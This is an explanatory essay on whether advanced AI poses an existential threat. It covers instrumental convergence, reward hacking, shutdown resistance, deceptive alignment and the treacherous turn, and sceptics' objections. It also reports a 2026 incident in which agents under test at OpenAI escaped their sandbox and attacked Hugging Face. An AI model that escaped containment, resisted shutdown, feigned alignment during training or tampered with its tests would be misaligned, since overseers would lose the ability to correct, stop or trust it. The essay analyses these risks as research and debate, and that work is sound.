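# Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat? The Arguments, the Researchers Dismissed as Alarmists, and the Case for Warning

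## What does it mean to call AI an existential threat?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. For most of the idea's history, mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed it. In September 2026 it was discussed at a closed briefing at the US Capitol and a session of the UN Security Council. Two months earlier, AI systems under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken out of their test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the people who invented the methods behind modern AI think the danger is real and near, while others of equal standing think it is baseless. They disagree partly because people use the phrase "existential risk" to mean several different things.

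### Extinction, disempowerment and recoverable catastrophe

Much of the literature uses the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Extinction can therefore be an existential catastrophe only if it comes far too early.

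Bostrom treats extinction as different in kind from other very large disasters, drawing on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though most people think the opposite. He reasoned that only the total war would prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

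That arithmetic rests on the moral premise that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet, which Bostrom says is a simplification. Many people reject it. They can discard the 10^16 figure and still worry about extinction, because they can think that the death of everyone now alive would be the worst event in history, but the claim that tiny changes in the risk should outrank everything else depends on the premise.

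Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people die. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people who can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and distinguishes a mild form from a severe one. In the mild form, people stay comfortable, perhaps on income from capital or state payments, while machines make more and more of the economic decisions and the economy gradually comes to serve purposes that have little to do with what people want. In the severe form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

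Kulveit and colleagues count even the mild form as an enormous loss of human potential. This is a value judgement as much as a forecast. A reader could accept the whole forecast and still deny that prosperous, powerless people have suffered an existential catastrophe. That is harder to deny in the severe form, which could end in extinction.

A catastrophe is not existential if humanity recovers from it. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes between "endurable" disasters, which the victims can recover from or cope with, and "terminal" ones, which kill or irreversibly cripple them. The Spanish flu and both world wars were endurable for humanity as a whole, and they barely show on a graph of world population. Suppose someone used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people. That would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe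 if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom expects that they eventually would, even after a complete collapse of civilisation, unless something in particular prevented recovery.

SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, uses the term "catastrophic risk", which has a much lower threshold than existential risk. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the term covers a single incident in which such a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that writes about catastrophic risk in this sense may mean an event with fewer victims than an airliner crash.

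### Three routes

The literature describes three main ways in which AI could bring about such outcomes.

Misuse means that people use AI as a weapon or a tool of oppression, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help develop a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that keeps acting in ways they do not want. Gradual handover means that firms, governments and individuals pass one decision after another to machines that do the job better or more cheaply, until human choices have little effect on what happens. This can happen without anyone intending harm or any AI resisting control.

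The same route can lead to different outcomes. A pathogen might kill thousands or everyone, and a slow handover might leave people comfortable or extinct. People also categorize the dangers differently. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, lists catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. The scheme above would count a small group using AI to rule the world as misuse, and if the group's rule never ended, everyone else would have permanently lost their say.

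"Loss of control" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, uses the term in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve it for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A temporary failure of control might meet the panel's definition, but the Hugging Face attack does not meet the stricter one because people stopped it.

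Gradual handover is the newest of the three in the literature. Older accounts mostly imagined AI systems seizing power quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

### How the systems work, and what the words mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build one by training a neural network, rather than writing its rules by hand as they would for accounting software. The network consists of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a piece of data, such as text, and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real data and adjusts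 the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. According to Bengio and colleagues, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the weights encode grammar, chemistry, programming and much else.

In post-training, the next stage, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for some outputs and penalized for others. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer, or on an automatic check that a sum is right or a piece of code runs. These rewards and penalties are used to adjust the weights again.

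Training produces whatever scores well, and developers then have to test the model to find out what they have made. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behavior is often hard to predict "even for developers". A model can also score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can earn the reward by tampering with the tests.

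Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. "Goal" here means what a system's behaviour consistently steers towards, which need not involve wishes or consciousness.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Developers typically build one by wrapping a model in software that lets it plan, create files, act on the web and delegate jobs to other agents. The difference from a chatbot matters for safety because a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent can carry out the step itself.

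Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Many worries about superintelligence involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. A very fast version of this is called an intelligence explosion. Some researchers object to these terms. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Arthur Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, though he declined to call the concept absurd.

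P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number is hard to interpret unless that person says which outcomes count as doom, by what date, and whether the estimate assumes that someone builds AGI.

### AI in December 2026

AI systems can do much more than they could in 2023. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and companies were running agents by the hundred. Jason Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that hundreds of agents acted together to attack Hugging Face.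 OpenAI later disclosed further hacks, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. The same month Anthropic, a rival developer, said that its Claude AI had helped to discover an enzyme system with properties similar to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. But a system that does expert work in one field can still fail at something a child finds easy.

### Three laureates and three questions

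Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computer science's Nobel Prize. They won it for breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Frontier models are deep neural networks, and few people have a better claim to have made them possible.

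They no longer agree about where those systems lead. Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize as well, thinks that an AI given a harmless instruction could derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, with no bad actor involved. Ma also reports that Hinton thinks a much smarter AI would often take control because that is how to get things done, and that he sees immense promise for AI in medicine. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that the dangers are "real and imminent", but granted that the future "remains uncertain and debated". LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now at his own company, AMI Labs, told Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

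The two camps partly agree about the Hugging Face attack. LeCun blames the sandboxes, the supposedly sealed environments in which companies test agents, which he calls "leaky and horribly designed". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI agrees that the immediate lesson is about neglect of basic cybersecurity. They disagree about whether better engineering would solve the problem or might only delay it. LeCun says that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". The panel thinks that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions, and that today's safeguards may not work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

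In arguments like this one, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the threat is real, how likely it is, and whether researchers should raise an alarm. The threat is real if some credible chain of events leads from the systems people are building to extinction or permanent disempowerment, even if the odds are one in a million. The panel is careful to separate the first two questions. It examines how the mechanisms behind the 2026 attack could lead to something worse, but does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

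Whether to raise an alarm depends on the odds, the stakes and how the alarm itself affects people. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. A sensible person stays out, even without proof of the lion, if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit. Jordan worries about the harm done by the warning. He told Cerf that far-fetched talk about superintelligence is fine behind the scenes but "very, very harmful" once it becomes the dominant discourse, for young people among others. LeCun, in his interview with Forlini, called it "incredibly destructive" for the heads of AI companies to say that AI could kill everyone. Critics of such warnings often call the people who give them alarmists or doomers. But the harm a warning does is separate from its truth. Someone who shares Jordan's worry about public fear could still put the risk at 10%, and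 someone who thinks the risk is tiny could still want parliaments to discuss it.

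## How could advanced AI end or permanently disempower humanity?

Loss of control gets more attention in the literature than misuse or gradual handover, and it has the most developed argument behind it. In its usual form the argument has six premises:

1. AI can come to exceed human ability in nearly every field, perhaps quickly, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965.
2. A system's ability does not fix its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis, and he built on it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).
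3. Training does not reliably instil the goals that developers intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued this in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a much bleaker version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).
4. Most goals favour self-preservation and gathering resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made an early case for this claim, which now goes by the name of instrumental convergence.
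5. A sufficiently capable system could defeat people's attempts to correct it, a possibility that Bostrom's 2014 book works out at length.
6. Competition pushes companies and states to build such systems anyway. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares the situation to an arms race.

If all six are true, someone will probably build a system that pursues the wrong goal and gains power over people to achieve it. It might still not gain enough power to disempower everyone permanently, and much of the recent philosophical debate is about whether it would.

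### Ability and goals

Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every person at such work would also be better than people at designing its successor. He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

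How fast this would go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later generation takes half as long as the one before: 6 months, then 3, then 1.5. All of them would arrive within 24 months, however many there are. In practice, a shortage of chips or the time needed to run experiments would cut the series short. If every generation takes as long as the last, progress is steady, and if each takes longer, progress slows.

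The speed of AI development matters because people need time to find and repair faults. A developer might need six months to notice a dangerous tendency, work out its cause and retrain the system. That is enough time if each new generation takes a year, but if it takes three months, the next system arrives before the developer has repaired the last one, and the faulty system may have helped to design it. Bengio worries most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, runs it on the enormous data and computing power already available, and ends up with "something like dynamite". He thinks society has a chance to adapt if AI improves slowly enough.

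The argument's other premises would still apply if AI passed human ability over several decades rather than in an intelligence explosion, though people would have more chances to correct their mistakes.

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Learning more physics would help it make more of them, and learning more about ethics would help it predict which people will object, without necessarily giving it any reason to stop.

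*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses the thesis only to argue that a system's intelligence does not guarantee that it will value human welfare or be averse to power. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and which ones developers will actually produce depends on training.

### What training instils

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. The machine gives no weight to anything they forget to mention, so it will sacrifice those things for the smallest gain on the objective. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised a similar worry in 1960. In one of Russell's examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the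 quickest way to run the medical trials.

Simple systems have made small mistakes of this kind. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of the larger argument, describes several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One agent, whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top and learned to stand the brick on end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy identify a less obvious source of error, which is that the rewards people choose often mix up what they ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Someone who rewards an assistant for saving money, because money will be useful later, might end up with an assistant that hoards it.

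Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its training had done little to distinguish the two goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be the normal outcome, because developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. They draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate sugar, because its energy helped them pass on their genes. Humans therefore evolved to enjoy sweet tastes, and later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Sucralose would have been very hard to predict from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would likewise end up with strange preferences only loosely related to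 its training, and that the best way to satisfy those preferences would leave no room for us. The analogy is suggestive, but developers, unlike natural selection, can deliberately inspect their systems, choose the training data and try again.

Thorstad thinks that modern language models have already weakened this part of the case. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model even then, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a system that has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge can tell that an instruction has unstated limits.

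Hinton partly agrees. In the interview that Ma reports, he imagines an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. He still worries because he thinks today's systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal someone gives them, with human well-being second. Such a system might derive its own survival as a subgoal, since it has to keep running to finish the job.

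Bengio responds to the point about understanding by arguing that a system can know what people want and not do it. This seems correct, and it limits what Thorstad's experiment can establish, because he tested a chatbot's answers and a model with dangerous goals could have given the same ones.

There is also a reason to expect training to produce such models. Imagine two systems in training. One has the goal its developers intended. The other has a different goal, but it can predict that if it misbehaves, the developers will alter its weights and it will no longer pursue that goal. It therefore behaves well during training. Both systems produce the same outputs and earn the same rewards, so the training algorithm does not favour the first. When human raters make mistakes, the second may even score higher, because it gives the answer they will like instead of the correct one.

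Penalising AI systems for seeking power can make the problem worse. Seeking power often leads to useful results, which earn reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that developers who penalise power-seeking whenever they notice it could end up rewarding systems that do it discreetly. This might lead to what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it.

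If this is right, good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of good goals, since systems with bad goals would also behave well. But it is not evidence of bad goals, and treating it that way makes the theory impossible to refute. Researchers need evidence that can distinguish the two hypotheses, for example from looking inside the network or from observing the system when it takes itself to be unsupervised.

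### Why most goals favour staying on

In a 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro chose a deliberately harmless example, a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so by its own standard almost any action that prevents this is worth taking. Russell makes the same point with "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Omohundro argues that the robot would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would protect its goals too, just as an agent that loves books would resist a change that made it want to burn them, because after the change it would work against what it now values.

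Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and he was careful to add that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

A toy example shows why the final goal matters so little. An agent can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose among outcomes B, C and D. Nobody knows its preferences, and every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely. Each outcome therefore has a one in four chance of ranking first, so staying on is best three times in four, even though the example doesn't assume that the agent values survival. If staying on gave it access to 99 outcomes instead of three, that would be the best choice 99 times in 100.

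Counting rearrangements gives the same result. Suppose an agent prefers shutdown, outcome A, and values A, B, C and D at 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign those values to the outcomes. In six of them, shutdown has the highest value. In the other 18, the highest value belongs to an outcome that the agent can reach only by staying on.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper they revised for publication in 2021, proved a general version. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function R gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most discounted reward. They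 define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't control that reward. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore how well an agent could do from s, averaged over many possible goals.

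In the toy example, suppose the reward of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches. After shutdown, its power is 1/2, the average value of one such number. If it stays on and can pick the best of three outcomes, its power is 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such numbers.

Turner and colleagues showed that when one choice leads to strictly more options than another, at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function's rewards among states favour the choice with more options or are indifferent. They also showed that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most reward functions make it best to avoid getting stuck in one particular state. Shutdown is usually such a state, and so is the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. Most reward functions therefore favour keeping Pac-Man alive, even though most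 of them have nothing to do with the game's score. But in one small environment in the paper, the choice that leads to more power is best for only a third of reward functions.

The theorem covers only perfectly optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, so it does not by itself describe the models that companies train. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also point out that developers try to choose good rewards, so not every rearrangement of rewards is equally likely.

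Turner has since become much more critical. In 2023 he added a note to his explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In real training, reward is a signal for adjusting the network's weights, and the finished model may pursue something else, or pursue nothing very consistently.

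Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the requirement of optimality and finds similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-making. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove, under some further simplifications, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This setup is closer to real training, but it still assumes that the agent has a definite goal.

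Thorstad has found a more awkward problem with the counting. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that the agent can never leave. In the toy example, this is like splitting outcome A into nine slightly different ways of being off. The shutdown side then has nine outcomes and the other side has three, so an agent with random preferences chooses shutdown three times in four. If this would work on a real system, the danger is easy to remove. If it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

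I think this significantly weakens the formal argument. It weakens Omohundro's chess robot example much less, because that example involves no counting and depends on what the robot needs to play chess.

### From some power to total power

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument requires a much stronger claim than "most agents would find power useful." Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For the argument to reach an existential catastrophe, agents must pursue power so single-mindedly that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Some misalignment is almost certain and harmless, such as a system putting slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

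Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He models an agent with randomly generated final goals and finds that power is useful for most of them, but that this often predicts little about what the agent will do. Suppose one option would give an agent control of a country's farmland and another control of its computer chips. Which option brings more power depends on what the agent wants to do. The prediction becomes more precise when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome, including the one it prefers. So instrumental convergence may help us predict little about today's systems but more about one that could realistically take over. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because aligning such agents may not be hard.

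The same issue comes up when predicting whether an AI would resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an existential catastrophe would badly set back many goals. An agent that gave significant weight to human welfare would have a reason to accept shutdown in the cases that matter most, where resisting could lead to catastrophe. To predict that it would resist, one has to assume that it cares very little about people or that its other goals outweigh that concern.

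As a remedy, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and that treat human decisions as information about it. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its user. Acting without permission is worth 0 on average. If the machine lets the user decide, and the user switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the average is +5. The machine therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone, as long as it remains uncertain and the user judges well. Nobody has shown that current training methods reliably produce machines like this.

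The loss-of-control argument is therefore weakest in its claim about how misaligned an advanced AI would be. There are good reasons to expect training to leave AI systems somewhat misaligned. The reasons to expect a system so misaligned that it would disempower everyone are much more speculative, and rest mainly on analogies and on the difficulty of checking whether a system is aligned.

Whether people could stop a badly misaligned system depends partly on its abilities. Bengio lists the skills that would make it dangerous: strategy, persuasion, inventing technology, programming and hacking. It would not need to outperform people at everything, because it could pay or manipulate them to do what it could not do itself. He notes that organised criminals might carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that their employer was an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can learn from failures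 only while the system is too weak to take over. Their safety methods have to work the first time they are used on a system that could, and nobody can fully test that in advance. Bengio accepts that other AI systems might help with the defence, but people would first have to be able to trust those systems.

Competition gives developers a reason to build something so risky. A company that delays a release to run more tests bears all the losses from the delay, while the danger it avoids would have fallen on everyone. It may also expect a less careful rival to go ahead anyway. Governments competing with each other face much the same incentives. Laws and agreements can change these incentives, so the premise describes only a tendency.

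None of this requires consciousness, malice or a robot body. The chess robot resists shutdown because that lets it play more chess, whether or not it feels anything. Hinton's carbon dioxide agent is dangerous without any hostility toward people. A system that can send messages, write software and move money can act in the world without a body.

### Misuse

In the misuse route, the AI may do exactly what its user asks. Bengio argues that the danger of a technology depends on how powerful it is, how much it can do on its own and how many people can get hold of it. Nuclear weapons are extremely powerful, but their materials are scarce and very few people control the weapons. Software is easy to download, and people can now instruct an AI in ordinary language. Biotechnology has also been getting more accessible, as companies make it easier for individuals to order proteins or microbes with new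 DNA. A small number of people with violent aims might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone has already told an AI agent to destroy humanity, in a project called Chaos-GPT, though it was a joke and the agent was nowhere near competent enough to do it.

An engineered pathogen would be an existential threat only if it killed everyone or left too few survivors to rebuild, which is far harder than killing a billion people. It would have to spread widely before anyone noticed, kill nearly everybody it infected, and reach isolated islands, submarines and polar stations while governments closed borders and laboratories worked on treatments. Few attackers would want a weapon that was sure to kill them too, but one who did might try to overcome these obstacles by releasing several pathogens together or designing new ones as defences improved. AI could help with that, but it could also help defenders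 detect outbreaks.

Cyberattacks are even harder to connect to extinction. An attack that shut down electricity and water across several countries could kill a great many people, but engineers could repair the systems. To lead to extinction, the attack would have to set off something worse, such as a nuclear war, or keep societies from recovering. Hacking probably matters more for the loss-of-control route, where an AI system could use it to obtain money or copy itself to other computers.

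For both weapons, the weakest part of the argument is the step from mass death to a world that never recovers. A dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe with far fewer deaths, if it lasted. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might disobey, and machines that did those jobs might remove this check. Whether the regime could last indefinitely is the least certain part, because it would also have to survive foreign rivals, splits among its leaders and the deaths of its founders.

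### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another is that economies and states need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and the customer earns wages too. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

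People could lose control gradually by handing AI one decision after another. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. AI workers need no rest and can be copied, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to spend years learning it, which speeds up the handover. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but mostly at narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work, people may have few complex tasks left to move to.

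The changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits needs its citizens' work less and has less reason to give them a say. Oil states are an imperfect precedent. Some allow their citizens little political influence, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, so Kulveit and colleagues do not think that aligning individual systems would be enough.

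The loss of influence would be existential only if it were worldwide and irreversible. Strikes and revolts have worked partly because rulers needed the people who took part, but rulers with machine workers and soldiers would not need them. If AI systems outbid people for necessities, those people would then have no way to get them back. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

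The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the process would be irreversible. For much of it, people would still own the companies, elect the governments and command the armies, and they would have AI advisers to help them see where things were heading. They could decide to stop. Kulveit and colleagues answer that coordination would be difficult, because any company or country that held back would fall behind, and because economic power would weaken political resistance. That is a good reason to expect people to lose some influence, but a less convincing reason to think that nobody would manage to reverse the process over several decades. The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* questions. If progress stalled while economies still needed large numbers of human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining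 power.

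## Why do some leading researchers think the danger is unreal or remote?

Few of the prominent sceptics think AI is harmless. They object to different parts of the argument, so a good answer to one of them may not answer the others. LeCun denies that a capable machine would want power. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of superintelligence rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects superintelligence eventually but does not see how it would lead to extinction.

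### Does intelligence bring a will to power?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people associate intelligence with a desire to rule because the two go together in humans. Humans descend from social primates that competed for rank, and their ambition evolved separately from their intelligence. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating each other. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, so on this view they would want to dominate people only if somebody built that desire into them.

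This is a plausible account of human ambition, and it fits the orthogonality thesis rather well, because if intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with harmless ones. But the argument for instrumental convergence never relied on ambition, as Russell told LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. His example was a coffee-fetching robot with no survival instinct or hatred. If a button would disable the person who might switch the robot off, its best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

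LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would build such a robot without safeguards. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off first. Pressing the button to prevent this raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so any penalty above 0.01 for pressing it removes the incentive. LeCun is right that a simple safeguard is enough when the designer has foreseen the danger, but Russell has reason to worry about dangers that nobody foresaw.

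LeCun's research aims to make safeguards a fixed part of the machine. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he published in 2022, describes a system that plans before it acts. One module estimates the current state of the world. Another, the world model, predicts what would happen after various sequences of actions. A cost module scores each predicted future, and the system carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. In later talks LeCun separates the task from the guardrails, so that in simplified form

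total cost of a plan = task cost + guardrail costs

Suppose a kitchen robot can finish chopping in 10 seconds by swinging a knife past someone's arm, or in 30 seconds by waiting for the person to move. If each second adds 1 penalty point and moving a blade near a person adds 1,000, the fast plan totals 1,010 points and the slow one 30, so the robot waits. In LeCun's design, every action has to go through this kind of calculation. A cost module calculates the penalties, and learning cannot alter the part of it that the designers fix. A chatbot, by contrast, produces its answer one fragment at a time, and safety training only makes bad answers less likely.

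That is a real advantage, but the calculation is only as reliable as the predictions it uses. A robot can measure how close a blade is to an arm, but it would need a trained network to recognise harm in general, and trained networks make mistakes. A planner that searches millions of plans for the one with the best score will tend to find plans whose harm the network has missed, which is another form of reward hacking. Developers also build today's frontier models differently, so this design does not make those models safer.

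LeCun argues that today's models aren't clever enough to take over. He told an audience in Seoul that outside mathematics and software they mostly reproduce knowledge that people already have, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear and rule humanity. His exception for mathematics and software is a large one, because AI systems are software and hacking is the skill that an escaping system would need most. His point about gradual progress is more reassuring, as long as people use the time it gives them.

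LeCun is probably right that a machine would not desire to dominate just because it was clever. But this does little to answer Hinton's worry, in the interview with Ma, about subgoals that a machine works out while following someone's instructions.

### Is superintelligence a confused idea?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth, and made his case in writing. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips.

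Pinker thinks the people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and extend it to a machine that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it has to get through observation and experiment. A brilliant astronomer in 1500 could not have discovered the moons of Jupiter by thinking harder, because nobody had a telescope. A drug trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, whoever designs it. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, makes the related complaint that the people who make AI tend to think of intelligence too narrowly.

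In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that if this continues, the models will at some point surpass people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just before AI reaches the human level.

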